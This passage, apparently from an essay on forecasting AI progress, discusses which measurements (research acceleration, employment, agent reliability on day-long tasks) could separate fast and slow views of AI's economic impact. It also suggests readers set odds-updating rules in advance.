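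The research measurements could distinguish the fast and slow views during 2027. Work hours, employment and robot production cannot do so before 2028, because neither view expects AI to transform the wider economy by then. If employment remained stable for two years after AI had surpassed the best human researchers, that would strongly support Narayanan's second claim.

To make these observations, outsiders will need more data from AI companies than Anthropic let METR publish. OpenAI has begun to release figures on agent use, experiments and how its researchers spend their time. In the joint essay, both camps said they were working together on metrics to distinguish the two futures they describe. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) has since announced STABL, a non-profit laboratory to gather evidence on recursive self-improvement, diffusion and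 bottlenecks.

A reader can also decide in advance how to interpret the results. For example, they might write down that they will double their odds on the fast view if agents need human help with fewer than 10 percent of day-long research tasks by the end of 2027, and halve them if the figure is still above 40 percent. Without a rule like this, if the acceleration stalls at three times the old pace, both sides could say they had expected it.
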